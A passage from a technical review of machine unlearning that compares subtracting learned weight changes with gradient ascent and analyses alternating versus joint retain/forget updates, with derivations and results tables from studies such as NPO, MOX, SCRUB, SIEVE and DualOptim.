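where $G_r$ and $G_f$ are the two gradients. Wherever these agree, a joint update would cancel the shared part, sparing abilities that both datasets use. Two random low-rank filters hardly overlap, so here most of the shared part doesn't cancel. Starting both adapters from the same $A$ would fix this at the first step, and the merge would be a filtered version of the true combined gradient. Another remedy is to run very many short rounds. The average of $A^{\top}A$ over random draws is proportional to the identity matrix, so the filters would average out, as the noise of mini-batches does. One to three rounds,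 the number in the main experiments of *Reveal and Release*, are far too few for that.

### Treating a whole training run as one step

Other fields have long used the weight change from a training run in place of a gradient, and their results indicate how short the run needs to be. The method closest to iterated unlearning is Alternating Tuning and Merging, which *ATM* (Zhou, Solombrino and colleagues, 2024) proposed for combining skills. Each round fine-tunes the current model separately on every task, averages the resulting weight changes (the task vectors), and adds that average to the model. The next round starts from the merged model. *ATM* describes one-shot merging as a single large, noisy gradient step that risks overshooting.

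To test this, they gave each image task a budget of ten epochs and divided it into rounds of different lengths. Ten rounds of one epoch reached an average accuracy of 88%, about 16 points higher than one round of ten epochs, which is essentially one-shot merging. Accuracy rose steadily as the rounds became shorter, while one-shot methods gained nothing from longer fine-tuning. One epoch was the shortest round they tried, so shorter ones might do better. This is good evidence for frequent merging, but the experiment only added weight changes, and its tasks weren't designed to oppose each other.

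Federated learning trains a shared model on data that stays on people's own devices. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced federated averaging in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. A server sends its model to a group of devices, each device trains it on local data, and the server averages the results. If every device takes one full-batch step, the average is exactly a gradient step. More local training breaks this equivalence but reduces communication, so they measured its effect on training. The table gives the number of rounds that a small network for handwritten digits needed to reach 99% accuracy in two settings, one where each device had a random mix of digits and one where most devices had only two different digits.

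| Local steps per round | Rounds, mixed digits | Rounds, mostly two digits per device |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (exact gradient step) | 626 | 483 |
| 5 | 179 | 1,000 |
| 60 (one pass) | 34 | 350 |
| 1,200 (twenty passes) | 18 | 173 |

Longer local runs helped a great deal when every device had similar data, but much less when the data differed between devices. In the dissimilar case, runs of five steps needed twice as many rounds as the exact gradient. Retain and forget sets tend to be dissimilar by construction, so the right-hand column is more relevant here. Very long local runs could stall or diverge on a different task, predicting text from Shakespeare's plays character by character. McMahan and colleagues suggested shortening the local runs as training converges, much as one lowers a learning rate.

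*Adaptive Federated Optimization* (Reddi, Charles and colleagues, 2020) later made the comparison with gradients explicit by calling the negative of the averaged weight change a *pseudo-gradient* and feeding it to an ordinary optimiser on the server. *FDA-Opt* (2025) explains that it is "pseudo" because it is not computed by differentiating a loss, although an optimiser can treat it as a gradient. This method has two learning rates, an inner one for the local training and an outer one that scales the pseudo-gradient. The outer rate plays the same role as a merge coefficient.

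Reddi and colleagues prove that this converges, on condition that the inner learning rate $\eta_l$ and the number of local steps $K$ satisfy, among other things,

$$K\,\eta_l \le \frac{1}{16\,L},$$

where $L$ here is an upper limit on the curvature of the loss. More local steps require proportionally smaller ones. For the toy loss above, where the largest curvature is 1, the limit is 0.0625, which is less than a single one of its steps of 0.1. The condition is sufficient for the proof and may be stricter than practice requires, but a run of thousands of ordinary steps is a long way outside it.

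They also find that the inner learning rate has to fall over time for the process to converge. Each local run drifts towards the optimum for its own data, and with a constant inner rate this drift never disappears, however small the outer rate becomes. In the entity-recognition run, the subtraction coefficient fell from 5 to 0.1, which reduced only the outer rate. Making the later rounds more like gradient steps would also require shorter adapter training or a lower adapter learning rate. The proof also assumes an objective with a finite minimum, which the combined unlearning objective may lack because cross-entropy has no upper limit.

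Long inner runs can also change which solution the procedure converges to. *On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms* (Nichol, Achiam and Schulman, 2018) describes Reptile, an algorithm for finding starting weights from which a model can learn new tasks quickly. Reptile picks a task, trains on it for $k$ steps, moves the starting weights part of the way towards the trained ones, and repeats. With $k = 1$ this is ordinary stochastic gradient descent on the average loss over tasks, but with more steps it converges to a very different solution.

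One example uses sine waves with random height and phase. The average of all such waves is zero everywhere, so training on the average loss produces a flat line and teaches the network nothing useful. Reptile also produces a network that outputs roughly zero, but this network can fit a new wave from ten points after 32 gradient steps.

The difference comes from the same curvature terms as before. For $k$ steps with learning rate $\eta$, the expected pseudo-gradient, divided by $\eta$, is approximately

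$$k\,\bar g - \tfrac12 k(k-1)\,\eta\,\bar c,$$

where $\bar g$ is the gradient of the average loss and $\bar c$ is the average of one batch's Hessian times another batch's gradient. Moving along $\bar c$ makes the gradients of different batches from the same task agree more, so that a step on one batch also helps with the next. The second term grows relative to the first in proportion to $(k-1)\eta$, and the whole approximation holds only while $k\eta$ is small. At two steps it is already present. In Reptile it is the useful part, but a procedure that is supposed to imitate gradient steps would count it as error.

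For long runs, Nichol and colleagues offer a second account, which they describe as informal. Suppose training continues until it reaches the nearest weights that fit the task perfectly. The learned change then runs straight from the current weights to that point, and adding a fraction of it is a gradient step on half the squared distance to the weights that fit the task, rather than on the loss. The toy example ended up close to this case, with a change that pointed at the minimum. For unlearning, this would mean that subtracting a fully trained forget adapter moves the model directly away from the nearest weights that fit the forget set, even if the forget loss rises faster in another direction.

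## Why subtracting a learned change is not the same as gradient ascent

As fine-tuning on the forget set lowers the forget loss, the gradient shrinks until further training hardly moves the weights. The learned change therefore has a limited length, and subtracting it moves the model by that length times the merge coefficient. Gradient ascent has no such limit, because each step raises the forget loss, which usually increases the gradient and makes the next step larger. The two procedures give the same result after one step of plain gradient descent but differ from the second step on.

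### The gap after two steps

Let $g$ and $H$ be the gradient and Hessian of the forget loss at the starting weights. Two descent steps with learning rate $\eta$ change the weights by about $-2\eta g + \eta^2 Hg$, so subtracting $\mu$ times that change moves the model by

$$2\mu\eta\,g - \mu\eta^2 Hg.$$

Gradient ascent with learning rate $\mu\eta$ begins with the same step, $\mu\eta g$. At its new position the gradient is about $g + \mu\eta Hg$, and the two steps together come to

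$$2\mu\eta\,g + \mu^2\eta^2 Hg.$$

Ascent therefore exceeds negation by

$$\mu(1+\mu)\,\eta^2 Hg.$$

The part with $\mu$ comes from descent slowing down, and the part with $\mu^2$ comes from ascent speeding up. If the loss curves downward along $g$, the sign flips and negation goes further than ascent.

Making the merge coefficient $\mu$ small does not eliminate this gap relative to the size of the update. Both procedures move the model by roughly $2\mu\eta g$, and dividing the gap by $2\mu\eta$ leaves $\tfrac12(1+\mu)\eta Hg$, which approaches $\tfrac12\eta Hg$ as $\mu$ shrinks to zero.

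### Fifty steps on a quadratic

An example with a single weight shows how large the gap becomes. Let the forget loss be $\tfrac12 h x^2$, where $x$ is the weight's distance from the value that best fits the forget set, and let the learning rate $\eta$ satisfy $\eta h = 0.1$. Each descent step removes a tenth of the remaining distance. After 50 steps, only $0.9^{50}$, or about 0.5%, of the original distance remains, so the learned change covers about 99.5% of the distance to the optimum.

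Subtracting that change once with $\mu = 1$ moves the model just as far in the opposite direction, which multiplies its distance from the optimum by 1.99. Fifty ascent steps each multiply the distance by 1.1, for a total factor of $1.1^{50}$, or about 117. With 100 steps instead of 50, the factor would be 2.00 for subtraction and about 13,800 for ascent.

The gap is much smaller where the loss is flat. If the curvature were a hundredth as large, 50 ascent steps would multiply the distance by 1.051, and one subtraction would multiply it by 1.049. In a model with many weights, ascent moves farther than subtraction mostly along the directions where the forget loss curves sharply.

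### Recomputing the change every round

Each round of iterated negation trains a new forget change, starting from the model left by the last subtraction. The further that model is from the optimum, the larger the new change is. Without retain updates, which can limit this growth, each round multiplies the distance from the optimum by $1 + 0.995\mu$. Ten rounds at $\mu = 0.1$ multiply it by 2.58, compared with 1.99 for one subtraction at $\mu = 1$, although the coefficients add up to 1 in both cases.

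Splitting the edit into more rounds would add little. Even infinitely many rounds whose coefficients sum to 1 multiply the distance by only $e^{0.995}$, or 2.70. The distance grows much more when the rounds continue past that total. Fifty rounds at $\mu = 0.1$ multiply it by about 115, close to what 50 ascent steps did, because each nearly complete training run is now equivalent to one ascent step.

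How often the change is recomputed also matters. In the table, every row uses 500 training steps and $\mu = 0.1$.

| Rounds | Training steps per round | Growth in distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 1.10 |
| 10 | 50 | 2.58 |
| 100 | 5 | 55 |
| 500 | 1 | 145 |

The last row is exactly gradient ascent with a tenth of the learning rate. Iteration therefore makes the analogy with ascent more accurate, but it also brings back ascent's growth, which a single subtraction avoids. *Reveal and Release* uses one to three rounds of long training runs, so it belongs near the top of this table. In its entity-recognition run, the same merge coefficient had more effect with each successive subtraction. Larger learned changes would produce this pattern, but the repairs between subtractions make the cause hard to identify.

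### Growth under cross-entropy

A quadratic loss exaggerates how fast ascent diverges, because its gradient keeps growing with distance from the minimum. The gradient of cross-entropy is bounded with respect to the *logits*, the scores that a model turns into probabilities. If the model gives the correct token a probability $p$, the gradient on that token's logit has size $1-p$. This shrinks toward 0 under descent, as $p$ approaches 1, and levels off at 1 under ascent, as $p$ approaches 0. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) uses this to show that ascent in a simple linear classifier diverges in proportion to the number of steps.

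In a simple example, a model has a single adjustable logit that chooses between two answers, and it gives the correct one a probability of 0.9. With a learning rate of 0.1, 200 descent steps raise the probability to 0.965. Subtracting that change once from the original logit lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.74. From the same starting point, ten rounds at $\mu = 0.1$, each with its own 200 steps of training, lower it to about 0.65, while 200 ascent steps lower it to below 0.0002.

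Negation has the least effect on what the model knows best, because the model has little left to learn and training produces only a small change to subtract. If the same model starts at a probability of 0.99 and trains for 2,000 steps, subtracting the learned change only lowers the probability to 0.97. Gradient ascent from 0.99 also starts slowly, but after 2,000 steps the probability is practically zero.

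In a deep network, the problem is worse than steady drift. The gradient with respect to the logits stays constant, but each layer's gradient also depends on that layer's inputs and on the weights of later layers, all of which can grow. *Stable Forgetting* analyses pure ascent on feed-forward networks and proves that if the logits grow without limit while the last layer's inputs stay bounded, that layer's weights must grow without limit. If the inputs are also unbounded, the gradients become arbitrarily large at some steps. The instability can then spread back to earlier layers.

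The theorem describes a limit but not how fast training approaches it, so the measurements matter more. The researchers trained low-rank adapters on Phi-1.5B, a small language model, with simultaneous ascent on the forget set and descent on the retain set. Within 1,000 steps, the gradients in the MLP layers (the feed-forward blocks of a transformer) reached a norm of about 100,000. Those in the attention layers, which combine information from different tokens, grew far less. *Crossing the Margin Cliff* (2026) reports that ascent with no retain term failed even faster. The loss on retained data exploded within tens of steps, and the model ended up producing noise.

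### Ascent and negation in experiments

Ilharco and colleagues compared subtracting a learned change, which they call negation, with gradient ascent when they introduced task vectors. They tried to make ViT-L/14, a version of CLIP, forget each of eight classification tasks while keeping its accuracy on ImageNet, a broad image benchmark. Negation lowered average accuracy on the unwanted tasks from 64.8% to 19.0% and ImageNet accuracy from 75.5% to 72.9%. Ascent lowered accuracy on the unwanted tasks further, to 3.9%, but reduced ImageNet accuracy to 16.3%. On GPT-2 Large, ascent eliminated toxic outputs but raised perplexity on ordinary text above $10^{10}$, compared with 16.9 after negation.

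The design of this comparison favours negation. For negation, the researchers chose the largest merge coefficient that kept at least 95% of the original ImageNet accuracy, or kept perplexity within half a point of the original. They ran gradient ascent with the standard fine-tuning settings, which meant 2,000 steps for the image models, and did not stop it when other abilities began to fail.

An experiment in their appendix removes much of this advantage. They took the model that ascent had ruined and moved it part of the way back towards the original weights. Some of the resulting models balanced forgetting and ImageNet accuracy better than negation did. The direction ascent found was good, and the damage came from going too far along it.

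They also found that subtraction worked best on tasks where fine-tuning had improved the model most. On SVHN (photographs of house numbers), fine-tuning raised ViT-L/14's accuracy from 58.6% to 98.0%, and subtraction lowered it to 6.7%. On SUN397 (scenes), fine-tuning added only 14 points, and subtraction left accuracy at 50.8%. This fits the logit example. For abilities that a model already has in full, they recommend adding a change learned by ascent.

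*Platonic Task Arithmetic* (Park and Cho, 2026) provides a newer comparison, with the strength of negation set in advance. The paper mainly studies how to transfer task vectors between different image-text models, but it tests negation and gradient ascent as baselines for forgetting. It uses the same eight tasks and checks for damage on ImageNet and on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. The smaller ascent budget is ten passes over 200 images, and the larger is 30 passes over up to 2,500 images at three times the learning rate. The table gives changes in accuracy in percentage points.

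| Edit | Removed task | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation, coefficient 0.5 | −22.0 | −4.2 | −0.6 |
| Negation, coefficient 1.0 | −30.1 | −13.4 | −1.6 |
| Negation, coefficient 1.5 | −35.7 | −22.7 | −2.9 |
| Ascent, smaller budget | −48.7 | −46.7 | −15.0 |
| Ascent, larger budget | −52.3 | −69.7 | −42.6 |

The negation rows average over four models and the ascent rows over only three of those, so small differences between them mean little. Ascent forgets more than negation but does far more damage to other tasks. Its larger budget adds less than four points of forgetting, while accuracy falls by 23 points on CIFAR-100 and 28 on ImageNet. Negation also becomes less selective as it gets stronger. Raising its coefficient from 0.5 to 1.0 lowers accuracy by another 8 points on the unwanted task and by 9 points on CIFAR-100.

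Limiting the edit isn't enough to prevent collapse. In another test, Park and Cho trained a model to reproduce the negative of a fine-tuned model's image-text similarity scores. Those scores are bounded, so this objective can't diverge as gradient ascent does, yet CIFAR-100 accuracy fell from 73.3% to 7.4%. They point out that no working model produces the negative of another model's scores. Reversing the *change* that fine-tuning made is a much milder edit, because it preserves whatever fine-tuning didn't alter.

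The best evidence for ascent comes from a test with very small steps. In *Machine Unlearning for Speech Question Answering in Large Audio-Language Models*, Liu (2026) fine-tuned a seven-billion-weight speech model on facts about fictitious people. The aim was to make the model forget private facts, such as phone numbers, while keeping harmless ones, such as hobbies. Liu ran gradient ascent at one two-hundredth of the original learning rate and clipped the gradients, shortening any that exceeded a set length.

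| Passes of ascent | Private facts leaked | Harmless facts correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49.4% | 65.3% |
| 5 | 48.1% | 65.9% |
| 10 | 24.5% | 65.1% |
| 15 | 9.7% | 62.1% |
| 20 | 2.4% | 53.2% |
| 25 | 1.0% | 37.0% |

At 15 passes, ascent was clearly better than negation. Negation with a merge coefficient of 0.3 gave similar leakage, 8.5%, but left only 50.4% of the harmless answers correct. Even at about 1% leakage, ascent kept 37.0% of those answers correct, compared with 27.7% for negation. But the damage from ascent speeds up, as the theory predicts. Successive blocks of five passes reduced harmless knowledge by 3, 9 and then 16 points, so the good result depends on stopping in time.

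Liu's version of negation may also have been unusually harmful. Liu got the change to subtract by training the base model, which had never seen any of these people, on the private facts. That change probably encoded the general skill of answering questions about these people, which is also needed for the harmless questions. *Reveal and Release* trains its change from the deployed model, which already has that skill, so subtracting the change might do less harm.

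### Keeping the growth in check

The simplest remedy is to use a smaller learning rate for forgetting than for retaining, as *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) does. On its own, this only delays the problem. In the quadratic example, taking ten times as many steps at a tenth of the learning rate gives a factor of 145 instead of 117. Smaller steps help by giving the retain updates time to compensate and making it easier to stop at a good point.

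Negative Preference Optimization, or NPO, changes the loss so that forgetting slows down as it succeeds. Let $r$ be the probability that the current model gives a forget-set answer, divided by the probability that the original model gave it. NPO minimises the average of

$$\frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1 + r^{\beta}\right),$$

where $\beta$ is a positive constant. Differentiating gives the ascent update for each answer multiplied by

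$$\frac{2r^{\beta}}{1 + r^{\beta}}.$$

At the start $r = 1$, so the multiplier is 1 and NPO takes the same step as gradient ascent. As the answer becomes less likely, the multiplier falls towards zero. When the answer is a hundred times less likely than at the start, NPO's step is 2% of the ascent step with $\beta = 1$ and 77% with $\beta = 0.1$. As $\beta$ approaches zero, NPO becomes gradient ascent.

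Zhang, Lin and colleagues prove that NPO moves towards collapse exponentially more slowly than ascent. Combined with a retain loss, it was the first method to give reasonable results on TOFU when the forget set was half of the data, while earlier methods struggled with a tenth. But the loss reaches its minimum of zero only when the model gives every forget answer zero probability, so the model can keep drifting. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) therefore groups NPO with ascent among the methods that lead to uncontrolled optimisation.

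*Stable Forgetting* keeps the ordinary ascent loss but limits the adapter. It passes each entry of the adapter's product through a sine or tanh function before adding it to the MLP weights, so every entry stays between −1 and 1. With the sine version, gradient norms on Phi-1.5B stayed between about 10 and 100. TOFU's forget quality is the p-value of a test for differences from a retrained model, so a value near 1 means the test found no difference. Forget quality rose from about $10^{-15}$ with an ordinary adapter to 0.94, and general performance stayed at its original level. On MUSE, however, the score for retained knowledge fell from 55.2 to 42.1. The limit applies to each adapter separately, so the total change could exceed it if a procedure merged the adapter and trained a new one every round.

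Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Gradient Ascent Really Necessary?*, avoid ascent altogether. Their method, MOX (for "model extrapolation"), first trains the model to memorise the forget set better. A second term in the loss penalises any change in its predictions on the retain set. MOX then moves the original weights away from the memorising model:

$$\theta_{\text{forget}} = \theta_{\text{original}} - \alpha\,(\theta_{\text{memorise}} - \theta_{\text{original}}).$$

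This is negation with merge coefficient $\alpha$. It differs from the usual version in its retain penalty during memorising and in the larger coefficients tested, up to 8. The tests used Llama2-7B and the news articles in MUSE, where lower scores on the forget set mean more forgetting.

| Model | Verbatim recall, forget set | Knowledge, forget set | Knowledge, retain set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.4 | 63.9 | 55.2 |
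| Retrained | 20.8 | 33.1 | 55.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| NPO | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Plain negation | 57.2 | 66.2 | 55.8 |
| MOX, $\alpha = 1$ | 27.7 | 29.4 | 55.6 |
| MOX, $\alpha = 4$ | 1.2 | 1.6 | 54.9 |
| MOX, $\alpha = 8$ | 0.8 | 1.1 | 49.5 |

Ascent and NPO destroyed the model's knowledge of both sets, which shows that a loss with a floor doesn't guarantee a usable model. Plain negation did almost nothing, perhaps because the model had already learned the articles well. MOX did much better than either extreme. A coefficient of 4 suits suppressing knowledge but goes too far for data removal, because the retrained model still scores 33.1 on the forget set. A coefficient of 1 comes closer to that score.

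It is less clear why MOX beats plain negation by so much. Its larger coefficients can't be the whole reason, because even $\alpha = 0.5$ lowered verbatim recall to 36.5. The retain penalty should mainly protect other knowledge, and removing it made little difference to forgetting in a separate TOFU test. Plain negation may have used a coefficient below 0.5, but Huang and colleagues don't report its value.

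They also found that memorising and NPO move the weights in almost opposite directions. Subtracting a learned change therefore moves the model in roughly the same direction as an ascent-like method would, at least in this experiment, but the merge coefficient fixes how far it moves.

The proof that MOX avoids collapse covers only the memorising model, which is trained by ordinary gradient descent. The extrapolated model lies on the other side of the original weights, where no training has taken place. The argument for that model relies on the network being roughly linear near the original weights. This approximation should get worse with distance, which would explain why retained knowledge held steady up to $\alpha = 4$ but dropped by more than five points at $\alpha = 8$.

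## What alternating does that a combined update does not

Even if every retain and forget update were an exact gradient step, one round of alternating updates would differ from one step on the combined objective. The second update starts from weights that the first has already moved, so it follows a different gradient, and the curvature of the loss determines how different.

### One step in each order

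Let $g_F$ and $g_R$ be the gradients of the forget and retain losses at the current weights $\theta$, and let $H_F$ and $H_R$ be their Hessians. A forget step of size $a$ is ascent, so it moves the weights to $\theta + a g_F$. The retain gradient there is about $g_R + aH_R g_F$, and a retain step of size $b$ then gives

$$\theta + a g_F - b g_R - ab\,H_R g_F.$$

Everything before the last term is the combined step. If the retain step comes first, the last term is $-ab\,H_F g_R$ instead, so the two orders differ by

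$$ab\,(H_F g_R - H_R g_F).$$

The term $-ab\,H_R g_F$ corrects the forget step. Along a direction in which the retain loss has curvature $h$, the retain step cancels a fraction $bh$ of the forget step. This fraction is zero along flat directions, so the retain step doesn't undo forgetting that leaves the retain loss unchanged.

Suppose a model sits exactly at a minimum of its retain loss, as a well-trained model roughly does. Let the retain curvature be 10 along $x$ and 0 along $y$, with forget gradient $g_F = (1, 1)$, forget step size $a = 0.1$ and retain step size $b = 0.05$. The combined step moves the weights by $(0.1, 0.1)$ with no retain correction, because the retain gradient is zero at the starting point. The alternating forget step moves the weights to the same place, but the retain gradient there is $(1, 0)$, so the retain step changes the total movement to $(0.05, 0.1)$. This removes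 half of the movement along $x$, the direction that raises the retain loss. A second combined step would include the same correction, so with small steps alternating only makes the repair one step earlier.

Ascent does not correct the retain step in return. When the retain step restores some of what the model forgot, it moves the weights back towards the minimum of the forget loss. If that loss curves upward, its gradient is now smaller, so the next ascent step is smaller too. Forgetting by descending a loss that has a minimum works better. For example, if forgetting means training the model to answer "I don't know", a retain step that undoes some of this training makes the next forget step larger.

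### Splitting the same movement into more rounds

Suppose the forget steps have total size $A$ and the retain steps have total size $B$, both split evenly over $n$ rounds. Each round then has a forget step of size $a = A/n$ and a retain step of size $b = B/n$, so its order term is proportional to $AB/n^2$. The sum of these terms over $n$ rounds is proportional to $AB/n$, so doubling the number of rounds halves the accumulated difference from a combined update.

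A single weight $x$ shows this. It starts at 0, forgetting pushes it upward at a constant rate, and the retain loss is $\tfrac12 x^2$. Both totals are 1.

| Rounds | Final $x$, forget step first | Final $x$, retain step first | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.375 | 0.750 | 0.375 |
| 4 | 0.513 | 0.684 | 0.171 |
| 8 | 0.574 | 0.656 | 0.082 |
| 16 | 0.604 | 0.644 | 0.040 |

Here the retain-first order gives the same result as the combined steps because the forget gradient never changes. Both columns approach 0.632 as the number of rounds grows.

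The argument requires each phase to shrink as rounds are added. A full adapter training run does not shrink, because it continues until the loss has almost stopped falling. In this example, a full retain run merged at full strength returns $x$ to 0. If each forget phase moves $x$ by a distance $d$, forget-first rounds end at 0 and retain-first rounds end at $d$, regardless of the number of rounds. The entity-recognition run in *Reveal and Release* looks more like this case than like the table, because it swings widely after every merge.

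Smaller merge coefficients reduce the gap between alternating and combined updates, but alternating still does not approach a step along the combined gradient. A retain gradient step corrects steep directions of the retain loss more than shallow ones, whereas merging a converged retain adapter with coefficient 0.1 corrects a tenth of the error in both.

### Phases an epoch long

SCRUB, the method Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues present in *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning* (2023), trains a copy of an image classifier to match the original's predictions on the retain set and diverge from them on the forget set. When they optimised both aims together, the loss oscillated, which they attributed to interference between the two, so they alternated between them instead.

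SCRUB therefore spends one epoch on the forget set (a "max-step") and the next on the retain set (a "min-step"). Each epoch contains many optimiser steps. The max-steps stop after a set number, between 2 and 10 in the settings Kurmanji and colleagues list, so that the remaining min-steps can restore performance on the retain set without further max-steps damaging it. Kurmanji and colleagues also cut the learning rate to a tenth during the run and call this crucial for controlling the oscillation. This fits the derivation above, since a tenfold cut in both $a$ and $b$ makes the order term a hundred times smaller.

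The SCRUB ablations used a few hundred images in five classes. With max-steps alone, the model forgot but also got worse on retained and validation images. With too few max-steps, the forget error fell again as the min-steps went on, so the min-steps were re-teaching the forget set. A longer run with equal numbers of both and no closing min-steps never reached a good balance between forgetting and retaining. These are only training curves from very small experiments, but the pattern is plausible because nothing corrects the last phase of an alternating run. In SCRUB that phase is a repair, which risks restoring forgotten data, and in *Reveal and Release* it is a subtraction, which risks leaving the model damaged.

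Kurmanji and colleagues reported strong results for SCRUB on several goals, including undoing a deliberate mix-up of two classes when the forget set held every mislabelled image. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (Goel, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) later tested SCRUB and other methods when developers had found only some of the bad data. No method handled both mixed-up labels and images with a hidden trigger pattern. Retraining without the identified examples also failed, even when they made up 80% of the bad data, so the failure isn't specific to alternation.

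The method in *SIEVE* (Goh, Cap and colleagues, 2026) uses even longer phases. It aims to remove some facts about a person, such as a date of birth, from models that handle both images and text, while keeping others, such as a hobby. Each epoch goes through the whole forget set and then the whole retain set, updating the same LoRA adapter throughout. With 3,000 forget examples, 5,197 retain examples and a batch size of one, each phase lasts thousands of updates.

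Goh and colleagues analyze one forget step followed by one retain step. They bound how much the forget step can raise the retain loss and show that a small enough retain step lowers it again. They point out that these are local bounds on single steps, whereas their implementation runs many batches in each phase.

On LLaVA-1.5-7B, SIEVE reduced multiple-choice accuracy on forget questions about images from 69.7% to 20.1%, while accuracy on retain questions fell from 43.8% to 39.2%. Joint gradient difference did worse on both, with 45.5% on forget questions and 26.4% on retain questions. But the methods also use different losses. SIEVE pushes some of the model's internal activations towards zero on forget examples and keeps them close to the original model's on retain examples. When Goh and colleagues removed only the part that keeps retain activations in place, retain accuracy dropped to 18.5%,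 below the joint method's 26.4%. Training still included a separate retain phase with ordinary cross-entropy, so the phase alone did little to preserve retain accuracy. They did not try shorter phases or a joint version of the same losses.

### What momentum carries between updates

Most optimisers follow a running total of past gradients, called momentum, instead of the current gradient alone:

$$m \leftarrow \alpha m + g, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta m,$$

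where $\alpha$ is often 0.9. If alternating updates share one optimiser, this total mixes the two objectives. Let $p$ be the gradient of the forgetting objective, written as something to minimise, and $q$ the retain gradient. If both stay constant and the updates take turns, the forget update settles in the direction $p + \alpha q$ and the retain update in the direction $q + \alpha p$.

With $\alpha = 0.9$ those directions are nearly identical. Even if $p$ and $q$ are perpendicular and equally long, the two updates have a cosine similarity of 0.99. Alternation with shared momentum is therefore close to a joint update. With five retain steps between forget steps, the forget update contains about 3.7 times as much retain gradient as forget gradient. The mixing also weakens repair, because a retain update that should correct the last forget step also repeats 90% of it.

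In *DualOptim*, Zhong, Luo and Liu (2025) give each objective its own optimiser. They tested this on an existing alternating method for making an image classifier forget a random tenth of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. In the table, distance is the average gap in percentage points from a retrained model across four measures. Spread is the average standard deviation across five different forget sets. SGD is gradient descent on mini-batches.

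| Optimisers | Distance from retrained model | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| One shared SGD | 0.51 | 2.33 |
| Separate SGD for each objective | 0.80 | 2.05 |
| One shared Adam | 1.35 | 1.29 |
| Separate Adam for each objective | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| Adam for forgetting, SGD for retaining | 0.44 | 0.66 |

Separating the optimisers halved the spread with Adam but barely changed it with SGD, so momentum is probably only part of the problem. A shared Adam optimiser also averages the squared gradients from forget and retain updates together, and this average sets the size of its steps. Zhong, Luo and Liu found that forget gradients under SGD were much larger and more variable than retain gradients, so a shared average would suit neither.

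They also prove that the worst-case variance is no higher with separate momentum than with shared momentum. The proof assumes that forget and retain gradients are essentially uncorrelated, which may not hold for language models.

Iterated adapter training avoids the mixing because each new adapter consists of new matrices, so the optimiser's running averages start from zero. Only the merged weights carry over from one phase to the next. Resetting the optimiser also discards the averages built up in earlier phases of the same kind, whereas DualOptim keeps them.

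### Four schemes on TOFU

*DualOptim+* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of updating language models with the same losses: joint updating, plain alternation with a shared optimiser, DualOptim, and DualOptim+, which alternates with a mixture of shared and separate optimiser states.

The mixed scheme keeps a shared running average of all gradients and, for each objective, a separate running average of the difference between its gradients and the shared average. A forget update uses the sum of the shared average and the forget objective's average difference. If the gradients stayed constant, this sum would equal the forget gradient, which is also what a separate optimiser would use, so any advantage must come from how the scheme responds as gradients change. The shared average may help here because it updates at every step, while a separate forget optimiser updates only on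 forget steps.

The table shows results for forgetting 5% of TOFU's fictional authors with a loss that trains the model to answer "I don't know". Forgetting is the average of two scores, which measure how far the answers depart from the true ones and how closely they resemble a proper refusal. Higher is better in every column.

| Scheme | Phi-1.5, forgetting | Phi-1.5, utility | Llama 2, forgetting | Llama 2, utility |
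|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 65.4 | 36.3 | 74.4 | 55.6 |
| Plain alternation | 66.0 | 47.8 | 73.0 | 73.9 |
| DualOptim | 66.4 | 49.5 | 73.4 | 73.6 |
| DualOptim+ | 67.6 | 51.5 | 72.7 | 75.9 |

Joint updating lost far more utility than alternating for about the same forgetting. The same happened with a second loss, which pushes the model's predictions on forget questions towards uniform uncertainty. On Llama 2, utility was 57.2 with joint updating and 75.6 with plain alternation.

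These schemes differ in the number of forget updates as well as in their order. Every run had 300 steps. Joint updating used a forget gradient in all of them, while the alternating schemes took five retain steps for each forget step and so made only 50 forget updates. Two further tests on Phi-1.5 help to separate the effects. With one retain step per forget step, plain alternation scored 55.8 overall, against 53.8 for the best joint run in a search over forget weights and learning rates. Cutting the forget weight to a tenth raised joint utility from 36.9 to 42.8, but it lowered the forgetting scores and didn't improve the overall score. Alternation kept a small lead, but joint updating still made twice as many forget updates in the one-to-one comparison.

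Zhong, Li and colleagues describe plain alternation as unstable and sensitive to tuning. The spread in the earlier image experiments is the clearest evidence for this. On TOFU, however, the overall score only varied between 55.1 and 56.3 as the number of retain steps per forget step changed from 1 to 14.

Separate optimisers aren't always an improvement either. In another test, Llama-3-8B-Instruct was trained to forget 20 real people, with its own answers about them as the forget set, much as in *Reveal and Release*. With the uncertainty loss, its average score on five general benchmarks fell from 56.9 to 48.0 under plain alternation and to 41.7 under DualOptim. It fell to 44.8 under joint updating and to 51.4 under DualOptim+.

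The most relevant result for iterated unlearning comes from repeating the TOFU test with rank-8 adapters on Llama 2. With the "don't know" loss and 5% of the authors to forget, joint updating had a utility of 68.8, against 70.5 for plain alternation, so most of the gap seen in full-weight training had disappeared. Joint updating also had the better overall score whenever the model had to forget 5% or 10% of the authors, by 0.9 to 3.6 points depending on the loss, mostly because plain alternation forgot less. Zhong, Li and colleagues suggest that a low-rank change has too little freedom for larger forgetting tasks, and they separately observe that adapters greatly reduce the utility loss from joint updating. The large advantage of alternation in full-weight training is therefore weak evidence for alternating between adapters.

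### Giving forgetting strict priority

Both joint and alternating updates leave the balance between forgetting and retaining to step sizes, weights and the choice of last phase. Reisizadeh, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *BLUR*, instead write the priority into the problem:

$$\min_{\theta \in \Theta} L_R(\theta), \qquad \Theta = \arg\min_{\theta} L_F(\theta).$$

Here $L_F$ is a forgetting loss to minimise, and $L_R$ is the retain loss. The inner problem is to find all the weights that forget as well as possible, and the outer problem is to pick the ones among them that retain the most. This is called a *bilevel* problem.

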